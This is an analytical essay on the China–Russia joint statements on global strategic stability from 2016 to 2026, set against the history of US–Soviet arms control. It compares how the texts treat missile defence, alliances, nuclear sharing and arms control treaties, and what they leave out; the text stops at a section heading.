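# China–Russia Joint Statements on Global Strategic Stability since 2016

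## What is strategic stability, and why do China and Russia issue statements about it?

In nuclear strategy, strategic stability originally meant a condition in which no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s, and Washington and Moscow later used it as a basis for arms control. China and Russia want the term to cover much more. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin signed a joint statement on the subject in Beijing on 25 June 2016. According to the summary in China Daily's *Global strategic stability* (2016), they called the concept centred on nuclear deterrence outdated and asked other governments to take a wider view. The two countries issued two more statements devoted to the subject, in 2019 and 2025, and also addressed it in their general summit declarations.

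The disagreement over the term matters in practice. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and the researcher Umi Ariga notes in *Who Wants Stability?* that Washington has been trying to move from arms control with Russia alone to talks that include China. If the three countries ever negotiate limits, they will need some common idea of what the limits are for.

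### Striking first and striking back

The idea of strategic stability grew out of a worry about surprise attack. Michael Gerson's chapter in *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) discusses two American books from 1946. Bernard Brodie thought that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities, and that a country could avert war by keeping the ability to retaliate in kind. William Borden expected a nuclear war to open with an attack on the other side's nuclear forces, since a country that destroyed those could win at the outset. Strategists now use "counterforce" for any attack, nuclear or conventional, on an opponent's nuclear forces and the systems that command them. The ability to retaliate is now known as second-strike capability, which a state has if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to hit back.

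As one side gets better at counterforce, the other can rely less on its second strike. A government that doubts its weapons would survive has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, and an opponent who knows this has a reason to fire even earlier. Thomas Schelling, the economist who gave the theory its classic form in 1960, recalls in his foreword to the same volume that in 1957 a US government committee concluded the American retaliatory force could not be relied on to survive an attack. The word "stable" came from elementary physics, where an equilibrium is stable if it recovers from a disturbance rather than collapsing.

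The United States made its nuclear forces harder to destroy in a first strike, mostly through engineering. The Air Force kept some bombers in the air at all times. It gave up missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and put solid-fuel missiles in hardened silos. The Navy put other solid-fuel missiles on submarines. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara then told the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviet Union making its own weapons invulnerable. Some senators asked why he did not prefer an enemy the United States could disarm. McNamara answered that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they believed their own forces were vulnerable. The least intuitive part of the theory is that each side benefits when the other side's weapons are safe from attack.

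A simple calculation shows that the design of weapons matters here as well as their number. Suppose that each side has 100 missiles in silos, and that an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 50. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 on the other side and keep 80 in reserve. The two sides are equal in both cases, but striking first pays only when the missiles carry many warheads. (Real arsenals include submarines, which make such a clean result much harder to get.)

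Analysts usually split the concept into crisis stability and arms race stability, which together make up the narrow concept of strategic stability. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines a crisis as stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. Arms race stability exists when that same fear gives neither side an incentive to enlarge or improve its nuclear force. Acton regards the two as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its weapons can fire them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours or days, redeploy them within months, or build more over several years. For example, Defence Minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert in October 1969 because he feared a Soviet attack.

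Acton also argues that a modern account has to include conventional weapons precise enough to destroy nuclear forces, and missile defences that might stop a retaliatory strike by surviving forces. So the narrow concept, though limited to certain motives, covers a fairly wide range of weapons.

Critics have long objected that states go to war over politics, and that the characteristics of missiles matter very little. Acton accepts the point about politics but replies that the theory was only ever about one path to nuclear war, in which a state fires because it fears that waiting would leave it too late. If relations break down for whatever reason, neither side should feel that pressure. This seems right as a defence of the theory, but the narrow concept leaves a good deal out, since two states can satisfy it and still be hostile enough to fight.

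A broad definition of strategic stability is not in itself a Chinese or Russian device, since others use the term broadly too. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START talks, observed that people also use it to mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, or even peaceful relations in general. The United States Institute of Peace's *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025), by a bipartisan American study group, includes political relations alongside the military balance in its definition. The important differences are therefore in what each government includes.

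### How Washington and Moscow came to share a definition

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. Such defences might stop the few weapons a country had left after a first strike against it, even if they could never stop a full attack. The two governments declared in the preamble that limiting these defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms. The principle that limits on offensive missiles and limits on defences against them depend on each other is called the offence–defence link.

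The treaty barred both countries from building a defence of their whole territory. Each could have two sites with at most 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The parties also gave up missile defence systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and promised not to transfer missile defence systems to other states or deploy them abroad. The treaty would have prohibited much of what China and Russia later objected to, such as interceptors in space.

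The phrase "strategic stability" took longer to acquire a meaning. Arbatov (2022), a Russian arms control specialist, dates the concept to the late 1980s, when negotiators needed a basis for deep cuts and found the 1970s formula of "equality and equal security" too vague. An article in Russia in Global Affairs dates the first mention to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already used the phrase in June 1979, when they affirmed in their *Joint Statement of Principles and Basic Guidelines for Subsequent Negotiations* that strengthening strategic stability served both their interests. They then promised negotiations based on equality, which tends to support Arbatov's view that strategic stability was not yet a separate basis for negotiations.

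In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* of 1 June 1990, the governments of George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev set out their aims for the talks that would follow the START treaty on strategic arms, then nearly complete. They would seek agreements to make forces more survivable, "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and establish "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses". They would also seek to reduce the number of warheads on each missile, with particular attention to heavy missiles and land-based missiles with multiple warheads, and to give priority to weapons that could survive an attack. Putting fewer warheads on each missile reduces the advantage of striking first, because a missile with many warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

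Experts disagree about whether the 1990 text defines strategic stability. Viktor Koltunov, a retired Russian general who helped run the General Staff's treaty department, maintains that it does not and that nobody at the time was trying to write a definition. The interviewer in Anufriev's *Past Treaties Have Fulfilled Their Purpose* put this objection to Arbatov, one of many who cite the text as the source of the definition. Koltunov has a point about the wording, since the text presents strategic stability as a goal, next to transparency and predictability, and has no sentence beginning "strategic stability is". Still, the governments agreed on how to pursue that goal in enough detail to show what they meant by it. The American political scientist Robert Legvold, interviewed in Pashina (2026), *A View from the United States on Strategic Stability and Arms Control*, called the 1990 formula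 probably the simplest definition available, but added that the nuclear powers have no common one.

It is harder to tell whether the two sides acted on it. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of arms control at the end of the Cold War, challenges the standard account that American policymakers negotiated to build stability into the treaties. A shared text is good evidence of a shared vocabulary but weaker evidence that both governments planned their forces accordingly.

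China was not a party to the ABM Treaty or the 1990 statement, and it had no seat on the commission that handled compliance disputes. Acton notes that many Chinese writers doubted that the classic theory could apply to China and the United States, because they thought stability required balance and symmetry between the two. China still benefited from the treaty, because a small Chinese force could threaten retaliation as long as the United States kept to the limit of one site and 100 interceptors.

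### Chinese and Russian declarations before 2016

The political ideas in the later statements appeared first, in the *Russian-Chinese Joint Declaration on a Multipolar World*, which Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin signed in Moscow on 23 April 1997. They called for a "new and universally applicable concept of security", opposed bloc politics, and expressed concern about attempts to enlarge military blocs. They did not mention strategic stability or missile defence. They described their partnership as "not directed against third countries", and a Russian official told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Russia, China Find A Cause Against West*, that the declaration did not mean confronting the United States in every instance. In May 2026, Xi and Putin still listed it first among the forerunners they named in the *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, published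 by Xinhua.

Military concerns entered the two countries' joint statements when the United States began to plan a national missile defence. On 10 December 1999 Jiang and Yeltsin called the ABM Treaty one of the pillars of strategic stability and agreed on the need to coordinate in "safeguarding global strategic stability" (*Sino-Russian Joint Statement*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2000). Their shared concerns already included an arms race in outer space and one pursued through information technology.

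In their *Joint Statement* on anti-missile defence of 18 July 2000, Jiang and Putin (2000) called the ABM Treaty the cornerstone of global strategic stability and accused the United States of seeking unilateral superiority. They objected to shorter-range missile defences in Asia if these strengthened "exclusive military and political blocs", and ruled out any role for Taiwan in foreign systems. As a remedy, they proposed arms control and a "new, just and equitable international political order". The two governments were already treating missile defence, alliances and the political order as one problem sixteen years before the 2016 statement, although they had not yet rewritten the definition of strategic stability.

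Putin's position was less fixed than this suggests. Six weeks earlier, on 4 June 2000, he and Bill Clinton had issued the *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000). There too he called the ABM Treaty a cornerstone, and the presidents agreed that offensive and defensive arms could not be considered in isolation. But he also accepted that the spread of missiles was a growing danger and might be a significant change in the strategic situation, and the two presidents noted that the treaty allowed for proposals to adapt it. With Jiang, he dismissed the "so-called missile threats" as a pretext and equated changing the treaty's text with scrapping it. Diplomats interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Sino-Russo unity against US missile shield plans* in July 2000 thought China and Russia were not united on the issue, and the contrast between Putin's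 two statements supports their view.

### What the US withdrawal changed

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), he argued that the danger now came from terrorists and "rogue states", and that the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against them. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Within days, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, work began in Alaska on a kind of missile defence site that the treaty had banned. The United States was now free to build missile defences at home, at sea, in space or on allied territory.

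The US decision to withdraw from the ABM Treaty removed a legal restraint on Russia's rival. Putin (2001), in *Statement by Russian Federation President V. V. Putin*, called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia. He explained that Russia and the United States, "as distinct from the other nuclear Powers", had long had effective means of overcoming missile defences. He worried more about a legal vacuum and asked for binding cuts in warheads. Boese, in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, reports that Putin also implied he would regard START II, which was not yet in force, as effectively dead. START II would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which the two governments had singled out in 1990 as a temptation to strike first.

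China was one of the "other nuclear Powers" Putin had referred to. Gill, in *Can China's Tolerance Last?*, judged that it stood to lose the most of any nuclear power, yet Beijing's reaction was milder than Moscow's. He attributed this largely to American reassurance. Bush telephoned Jiang before the announcement, and Secretary of State Colin Powell said repeatedly that the system was not aimed at China. According to Gill, most Chinese strategists thought the defences were years away and that more and better missiles could defeat them. They cared more about what the project revealed about American intentions, above all towards Taiwan, so missile defence was a political question for Beijing from early on.

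Gill expected China at a minimum to field more missiles and warheads, and also to move to mobile solid-fuel missiles, put missiles on submarines and perhaps fit several warheads to each missile. By 2025 the study group convened by the United States Institute of Peace had described an unprecedented Chinese build-up across the full range of delivery systems. Gill was right about the direction, but this does not show that the American withdrawal caused the build-up, since Gill saw modernisation as already under way and expected US plans to influence its course.

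### What a joint statement is, and why governments bother

A joint statement sets out leaders' common positions and intentions, but commits them to less than a treaty does. The ABM Treaty required ratification by both countries, registration at the United Nations and six months' notice of withdrawal, and a standing commission dealt with questions of compliance. The July 2000 statement had no such provisions. In it, Jiang and Putin "oppose", "call upon" and "voice their grave concern", and either could change his position without breaking the law.

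On 16 July 2001, Putin and Jiang repeated in the *Joint Statement Signed by the Chinese and Russian Heads of States* (2001) that the ABM Treaty should remain in its present form. Five months later, Boese reports, Putin more or less contradicted this by telling the *Financial Times* that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty. The two presidents had also signed a treaty on good-neighbourliness and friendly cooperation on the same day as the joint statement, so China and Russia could make binding commitments when they wanted to, but they have not made one on strategic stability.

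After signing a statement, the two governments usually have their ambassadors write to the United Nations asking it to circulate the text as an official document. They did this for the 2016 statement, according to the UN's record of the *Letter, 8 July 2016, from China and the Russian Federation* (2016). The UN gives the text a document number and issues it in the UN's six official languages, but does not endorse it, because no one votes on it. Russia and the United States had their own statement of June 2000 circulated in the same way.

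*A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), finds that the leaders' statements guide the work of ministries, security agencies and armed forces in both countries. The statements also help to gather support abroad. China and Russia, with Belarus, sponsored a UN resolution in defence of the ABM Treaty in 1999, and a similar one passed in November 2001 by 82 votes to 5, with 62 abstentions. China probably also issues joint statements because they let it take a position on the strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow without accepting limits on its own weapons.

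The main texts from 2016 to 2026 are these:

- 25 June 2016: joint statement on strengthening global strategic stability (the 2016 statement)
- 5 June 2019: joint statement on strengthening contemporary global strategic stability (the 2019 statement)
- 4 February 2022: summit declaration, Beijing
- 21 March 2023: summit declaration, Moscow
- 16 May 2024: summit declaration, Beijing
- 8 May 2025: joint statement on global strategic stability (the 2025 statement), with a separate summit declaration, Moscow
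- 20 May 2026: joint statement on multipolarity and a new type of international relations

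## What do the statements say, and how have they changed since 2016?

In most of the 2016 statement, Xi and Putin listed policies that in their view were damaging strategic stability. They explained what they meant by the term only near the end. The English quotations from the statement here are translations from the Russian version in the United Nations' *Letter from the Representatives of China and the Russian Federation* (2016), compared with the UN's Chinese and French versions. The versions differ slightly, in a few places enough to affect the meaning.

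### A definition in two parts

Xi and Putin wrote that the international community has traditionally treated strategic stability "as a purely military category from the field of nuclear weapons". They objected that this does not reflect how broad and many-sided strategic questions have become, and asked for a "broader and more advanced view". China Daily summarized them as calling the older concept outdated, which is a little stronger than what they signed. They complained that the concept is too narrow, which means it could still be correct as far as it goes.

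They then defined strategic stability as a state of international relations with two sides:

- **Political.** All states and groups of states strictly observe international law and the provisions of the UN Charter on the use of force and coercive measures. They respect the legitimate interests of all states and peoples when dealing with international and regional problems, and do not interfere in the political life of other states.
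- **Military.** All states keep their military capabilities "at the minimum level necessary for the needs of national security". They refrain from building up forces, and from forming or enlarging alliances, in ways that others could see as a threat and that would force those others to respond in order to restore the balance. They settle disagreements through dialogue and build mutual trust.

Very little of this comes from the theory of first strikes. Xi and Putin did not mention surprise attack, the survival of retaliatory forces or the pressure to fire early in a crisis. The word "nuclear" occurs only once in the statement, in the sentence about the view they wanted to replace. The clause about forcing others to respond keeps the idea of arms race stability, but it covers forces of every kind, and alliances as well as weapons.

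The same pair of countries can be stable under one concept and unstable under the other. Suppose two hostile states keep their nuclear weapons on submarines that nobody can find, and one finances opposition parties in the other. Their relationship is stable under the narrow concept, because neither gains by striking first, but unstable under the broad one, because one is interfering in the other's politics. Suppose instead that two friendly states keep their missiles in silos that a first strike could easily destroy. They could meet every condition of the 2016 definition as long as neither built up its forces, but if they quarrelled, each would have a reason to fire first.

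The 2016 definition is also hard to apply. Each state decides for itself what its security needs, so a government can describe any force it is willing to defend as the "minimum". Xi and Putin gave no numbers, named no types of weapon that would exceed the minimum and suggested no way of checking whether states kept to it. Under the clause on threatening behaviour, the state that feels threatened judges whether a build-up or an alliance is a threat. Poland could apply the clause to Russian missiles in Kaliningrad, and Japan to the growth of the Chinese navy, as easily as Beijing can apply it to American missile defences in South Korea.

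The definition of stability works better as a list of demands than as a test of whether a particular situation is stable, because relations in which every state obeys the UN Charter and keeps only the forces it needs have probably never existed. This is easier to see in the Chinese version. The Russian text lists features of a stable world ("strict observance", "respect"), while the Chinese text uses the verb "should" in the same passages, which turns the description into a set of obligations.

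### What Xi and Putin objected to in 2016

Xi and Putin blamed the decline of strategic stability mainly on "individual states and military-political alliances" that sought decisive military superiority so they could use or threaten force without hindrance. They wrote that these states pursued their own security at the expense of others and refused to discuss limits on the weapons that gave them their advantage.

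The charge about security at others' expense rests on the principle now called indivisible security. The 2016 statement already contained this idea under the older label of undiminished security. PISM dates the concept's first appearance to 2023, but it compared only the summit texts from 2022 on.

Missile defence caused the presidents "particular concern". They singled out two American systems. The United States was installing Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of a naval missile defence system, in Europe, and planned to deploy THAAD, which intercepts shorter-range missiles, in north-east Asia. The presidents thought the official reasons for these deployments were pretexts. The strength of the wording varies by language, and neither government consistently got the stronger version. The Russian text says the pretexts often had "little in common" with real missile threats, while the Chinese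 and French texts say the deployments had nothing at all to do with them. But the Russian text calls the unilateral deployment of missile defences "destructive", where the Chinese text calls it "non-constructive".

China and Russia also objected to long-range precision weapons, such as those of Prompt Global Strike, an American project to hit targets anywhere in the world with conventional weapons within about an hour. They feared that such weapons could upset the strategic balance and start a new arms race. Their other military complaint was about weapons in space. They wanted negotiations on their draft treaty, the PPWT, in the version they had submitted in Geneva on 10 June 2014. Until there was a treaty, they wanted states to promise not to be the first to place weapons in space.

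On arms control in general, they referred to principles that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1978 and called for measures that are fair, balanced and good for the security of every state. They also proposed a convention against chemical and biological terrorism, citing Islamic State's use of chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria. This proposal does not obviously fit either concept of strategic stability, since even the broad one is about the conduct of states.

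Most of these complaints are about weapons, and an advocate of the narrow concept could have made several of them. The opening charge about the use of force concerns the political side of the definition, but few of the others do.

### Nuclear weapons return

In their 2019 statement, Xi and Putin wrote mainly about nuclear treaties. The official English text is in the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2019). The United States was about to leave the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement that had eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They expected this to reduce predictability and lead to an arms race. They also feared that New START, due to expire in February 2021, would lapse as well, leaving the two largest nuclear powers without arrangements for "mutual supervision and transparency" for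 the first time in decades.

China and Russia also called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a "prelude" to building a global missile defence system, and defended the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the treaty banning nuclear tests and the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. They asked nuclear powers to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their security policies. Their own view of stability was now mostly nuclear, although three years earlier they had complained that others thought about it in purely nuclear terms.

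The 2025 statement, which China's foreign ministry published in English as *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), contains the most developed military argument in the series. The two governments say that some nuclear powers and their allies are acquiring precise conventional missiles and basing them close to their opponents. They argue that an attacker could use these weapons, alone or together with nuclear ones, to kill an opponent's leaders and destroy most of its nuclear forces, then rely on air and missile defences to deal with "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". The attacker might call the attack preventive or pre-emptive, but the two governments insist that it would be a first strike.

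The same reasoning led Washington and Moscow to limit missile defences in 1972. In 2025, China and Russia objected to Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme announced that year, above all because they saw it as a complete rejection of the link between offensive and defensive weapons. They called that link "one of the central and fundamental principles of maintaining global strategic stability". Their 2016 definition of strategic stability does not mention it.

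Yamaguchi (2025), in *On the China–Russia "Joint Statement on Strategic Stability"*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cautions against overstating the change on the Chinese side. Beijing has long seen stability as a matter of political relations, but it has also based its nuclear strategy on a secure ability to retaliate, so it has regarded missile defence as a threat to stability. Yamaguchi does find that the two countries now describe the danger differently. In 2016 they worried mainly about the side effects of defences that the United States said were for smaller states' missiles. By 2025 the United States was openly planning to stop missiles from "peer and near-peer adversaries", a phrase the two governments quoted and took to mean themselves.

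By 2025, the two governments had dropped some of the nuclear content of their 2019 statement. They no longer asked nuclear powers to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their policies. They did not mention the test ban treaty, which Russia had ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification of in November 2023, or New START, even though it would expire in nine months. They did reaffirm the January 2022 declaration in which the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

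### Alliances, missiles abroad and nuclear sharing

The way the statements treat American allies has also changed. In 2016 Xi and Putin mentioned alliances in general terms, and in 2019 they left out alliance expansion. They returned to it in their summit declaration of 4 February 2022, opposing any further enlargement of NATO. According to PISM, China also said in that declaration that it understood and supported Russia's proposals for binding security guarantees in Europe.

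In March 2023 the two governments told NATO to keep to its commitments as a regional and defensive organisation, and expressed concern about its growing ties with Asian countries. They also objected to AUKUS, the partnership through which the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. These passages are in the United Nations' *Letter dated 28 March 2023 from the representatives of China* (2023).

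In 2024 China and Russia added that nuclear powers should not expand alliances or set up bases "close to the borders of other nuclear-weapon States" (United Nations' *Letter dated 4 June 2024 from the Permanent Representatives of China* (2024)). In their 2025 statement they moved this point near the top, several paragraphs before the US Golden Dome missile defence programme, and called such alliance expansion one of the most pressing strategic risks. In 2016 their first specific complaint had been missile defence.

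Ground-launched missiles on the territory of American allies are a newer subject. They were unlikely to come up in 2016, because the INF Treaty still barred the United States from having ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. In every main text since 2022, the two governments object to American plans to deploy such missiles in Asia and Europe. In 2024 they noted that the United States had begun to carry out these plans in Asia, during exercises they described as "clearly aimed at China and the Russian Federation", and condemned the deployments as a direct threat to both countries.

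In 2025 China and Russia extended the complaint to missiles that America's allies were buying or developing for themselves. The terms they put in quotation marks point to particular allies, since European members of NATO speak of "deep precision strikes", South Korea of a "kill chain" and Japan of "counterstrike capabilities". It makes sense to include these programmes under the broad concept of strategic stability, even though these allies have no nuclear weapons, but under the narrow concept they matter only to the extent that the missiles could help to disarm China or Russia.

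The 2016 statement does not mention nuclear sharing, the stationing of one state's nuclear weapons on an ally's territory. In 2019 Xi and Putin asked "some states" to end the practice and bring home all nuclear weapons stationed abroad. In their declaration of 21 March 2023, they extended this to all nuclear powers, saying that none may deploy nuclear weapons outside its territory and that those already abroad must return.

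Four days later Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. PISM describes this as a deployment within days, but by Putin's account the first warheads arrived only in June. PISM also says that China did not respond significantly. In the equivalent passages of 2024, the two governments left out the universal rule and objected instead to nuclear sharing within NATO and to nuclear weapons placed in advance near the borders of other nuclear powers. Belarus borders no nuclear power except Russia, so the new wording does not cover the Russian weapons there. The old wording had plainly become awkward, but nobody outside the two governments can say whether the drafters changed it to exempt those weapons.

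The demands have also grown. In 2024 the governments criticised the United States for providing extended deterrence, its promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary. By May 2026 they were calling on nuclear powers and their allies to abolish both nuclear sharing and extended deterrence as soon as possible, according to the unofficial English translation in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*. The United States could have met the 2019 demand by withdrawing bombs from a few European bases, but to meet the 2026 one it would have to end its nuclear guarantees. In the 2026 statement, the two governments also warned Japan against acquiring nuclear weapons and expressed concern about European countries whose politicians had spoken in favour of them.

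### Where the texts name the United States

Xi and Putin never named the United States in the 2016 statement, referring instead to "individual states" and "extra-regional forces". They also mentioned the American systems Aegis Ashore and THAAD, whose names appear in English in the Russian text. Two days later, a commentary in the Chinese outlet Huanqiu, *It Wouldn't Be Wrong for the US To Take the Sino-Russian Statements* (2016), suggested that Washington could fairly regard the texts as aimed at the United States.

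In 2019 China and Russia first accused a "certain state" of destroying arms control to suit its "geopolitical and even commercial needs", then named the United States. They criticised it over the ABM Treaty and missile defence, the INF Treaty, sanctions on Iran, the test ban and its refusal to let a group of UN experts adopt a report on weapons in space.

The two governments named the United States increasingly often until 2024. In that year's declaration they accused it by name of undermining strategic stability to preserve its "absolute military superiority", and promised to coordinate against what they called its policy of "dual containment". By contrast, the 2025 statement mentions the United States only in the full title of Golden Dome ("for America"), in the explanation of what AUKUS stands for and in a complaint about military biological research. Elsewhere it refers to "some" or "individual"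 nuclear-weapon states.

This phrase leaves only the United States, Britain and France as candidates, because the NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states and the other two issued the statement. The governments gave no reason for the milder wording. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency in January 2025 and was talking to Putin about ending the war in Ukraine, so Moscow may have wanted to avoid openly criticising Washington, but that is a guess.

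The table compares the main texts by topic. "Named" means the leaders name the United States when discussing the topic, and "implied" means they describe American policies or systems without naming the country. "General" means they raise the topic without accusing anyone in particular, and a dash means they do not raise it. For the summit texts, the table covers only the passages on security, arms control and technology. It leaves out the general declaration that accompanied the 2025 statement.

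| Topic | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 summit | 2023 summit | 2024 summit | 2025 | May 2026 summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | implied | named | named | named | named | named | named |
| Space weapons | general | named | implied | implied | named | named | named |
| Conventional precision strike | implied | – | named | named | named | implied | implied |
| Alliances | implied | – | named | named | named | implied, except AUKUS | implied |
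| Forward-based missiles | – | – | named | named | named | implied | implied |
| Nuclear sharing, or nuclear weapons abroad | – | implied | general | general | named | implied | implied |
| Arms control treaties | general | named | named | named | named | named | named |
| New technology | – | general | general | general | general | general | implied |

The treaties in the arms control row change over time, so the row looks steadier than it is. In 2022 the main grievance concerned the INF Treaty. From 2023 to 2025 the governments named the United States mainly over the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026, three months after New START expired, they regretted that the United States had not agreed to keep to the treaty's limits voluntarily, as Russia had proposed, and called the US attitude irresponsible. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden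 Dome plans* (2026) also reports the charge of irresponsibility and the claim that Golden Dome threatens strategic stability, so the unofficial translation seems reliable on these points.

The statements have so far covered new technology only briefly. In 2019 Xi and Putin warned that military uses of science could create new dangers and asked for discussions at the UN. The 2025 statement is the first of the three to mention artificial intelligence (AI), in one sentence on its military uses. By May 2026 the two governments were also accusing "some countries" of using AI to preserve their dominance.

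### What became of the 2016 definition

China and Russia's official definition of strategic stability is still the one in the 2016 statement. Xi and Putin have never withdrawn it, but the 2019 and 2025 statements do not repeat it. In 2019 they promised to act in the spirit of the 2016 statement and confirmed "the importance of the principles set forth therein". *Working Together to Maintain Global Strategic Stability and Promote World Peace*, by Zhang, a Chinese diplomat, presented the 2019 text to the public as the second of its kind since 2016. In 2025 the governments referred more loosely to "previous joint documents on this subject", without saying which. In May 2026 they affirmed that the positions of the 2025 statement remained relevant.

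The norm of minimum necessary forces does not appear in the 2019 or 2025 statement, and nothing like it appears in the security passages of the 2023, 2024 and 2026 texts. It may still formally stand, since Xi and Putin endorsed all the 2016 principles in 2019. That year they also explicitly repeated that arms reductions should be "equitable, balanced" and good for every state's security. This is much less demanding than a norm of minimum forces, because it applies only during negotiations and does not require a state to restrain itself at all times.

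The drafters may have left the norm of minimum forces out of the June 2019 statement simply because that statement has a different subject from the 2016 one. China's nuclear build-up, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise of minimum forces, is another possible explanation, but the dates do not fit it very well. Researchers found large fields of new missile silos in satellite images of western China two years after the norm had disappeared, though Chinese planners may have known by 2019 that the build-up was planned.

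The political part of the definition has lasted better, though more as a set of conditions for arms control than as a definition. In 2025 the governments described arms control as only one element of a wider effort to reduce conflict. They wanted nuclear powers to deal with the "root causes" of their disputes, and argued that preventing crises should take priority over trying to "manage" confrontation. They added that joint measures to reduce nuclear risks cannot last while some participants encroach on the "core interests" of others.

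On the narrow concept, two governments that distrust each other have more reason to install a hotline or notify each other of missile tests. China and Russia do not reject such measures, but they hold that these cannot be "truly effective" until the governments involved begin to resolve their political dispute. The 2025 statement thus describes the military danger in largely traditional terms and the remedy in broad, political ones.

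At the May 2026 summit, the political and military parts of the 2016 definition appeared largely in separate documents. *No change in course* (Bogusz and Rodkiewicz, 2026) identifies two politically significant documents from the meeting. The general joint statement contains the passages on Golden Dome, New START, missiles and nuclear sharing. The other document is a declaration on a multipolar world, available in English as TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Russian-Chinese Communiqué* (2026). In it, Xi and Putin called for respect for the UN Charter, non-interference and "indivisible and equal security", and opposed the expansion of military alliances. Much of this resembles the 2016 definition, but they did not use the term "strategic stability" in the declaration or discuss any weapon.

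The two countries have also gradually gone further in what they say they will do. In 2016 they said only that they firmly opposed American missile defences. By 2024 they were promising closer coordination to deal with American policy, and in May 2026, on missiles near their borders, they undertook to "work together to respond". In the summit texts of 2023, 2024 and 2026 they also promised joint exercises or training and joint sea and air patrols, but did not present these as a response to American missiles or missile defences. In the same 2026 joint statement, according to Xinhua, they described their relationship as one of "non-alliance, non-confrontation, and not being directed against any third country".

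### What the texts leave out

China and Russia never mention their own weapons programmes in the three statements on strategic stability, which is the statements' largest gap. In March 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a hypersonic glide vehicle, and justified them as an answer to American missile defence. Fifteen months later he and Xi wrote at length about the dangers of an arms race without mentioning any of these weapons. Yamaguchi similarly criticises China for not explaining its nuclear build-up, which he regards as a very large source of instability, and points out that nobody outside China knows what role its shorter-range nuclear weapons are meant to play. He also mentions the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an opponent might mistake one for the other.

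The wording of the complaints helps the two governments avoid mentioning their own weapons. In 2025 they condemned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles that nuclear powers deploy "outside their national territories". China keeps its missiles of this class in China, where they can reach American bases and allies. The PPWT covers weapons placed in space and force against objects there, so the governments could promote it without mentioning that China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2007. Russia carried out a comparable test in November 2021, and the later texts do not mention that either. Yamaguchi counts China as a major cause of the militarisation that the statements deplore.

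The statements also omit relevant facts about the treaties. In 2019 Xi and Putin blamed the United States for the end of the INF Treaty and did not mention the American charge that Russia had broken it by developing a prohibited missile. They criticised Washington for not ratifying the test ban treaty, which China had not ratified either. In 2026 they praised New START and regretted its loss, but did not mention that Putin had suspended Russia's participation in February 2023.

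The statements also omit some political events, which is odd because much of the 2016 definition is about politics. In that definition, Xi and Putin first asked states to observe the UN Charter's rules on the use of force. Russia had annexed Crimea two years earlier, and in February 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. The 2025 statement refers to relations that have "escalated to the threat of a direct military clash", but does not mention the war that produced the threat. Yamaguchi considers it unfair to attribute great-power rivalry to American policy alone, and lists the annexation, the invasion and China's conduct at sea among the other causes.

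Finally, China and Russia offer very little that would limit their own nuclear forces. The three statements do not mention China's pledge of no first use, which Russia does not share. In 2026 Russia declared that it "respects" China's position on nuclear talks with the United States, but the joint statement does not explain that position. China has so far refused to join the talks. Across the three statements, the two governments propose three new binding agreements, none of which would require them to give up any nuclear warheads: a treaty against weapons in space, a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention and a convention against chemical and biological terrorism.

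## Do missile defences and space weapons undermine stability as the statements claim?

China and Russia's military objection depends mainly on the scenario in their 2025 statement, in which a country strikes first and then uses missile defences to stop the weakened retaliation. The logic is sound, but the danger depends on how many weapons would survive the first strike, which differs greatly between China and Russia.

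### Why a defence can look offensive

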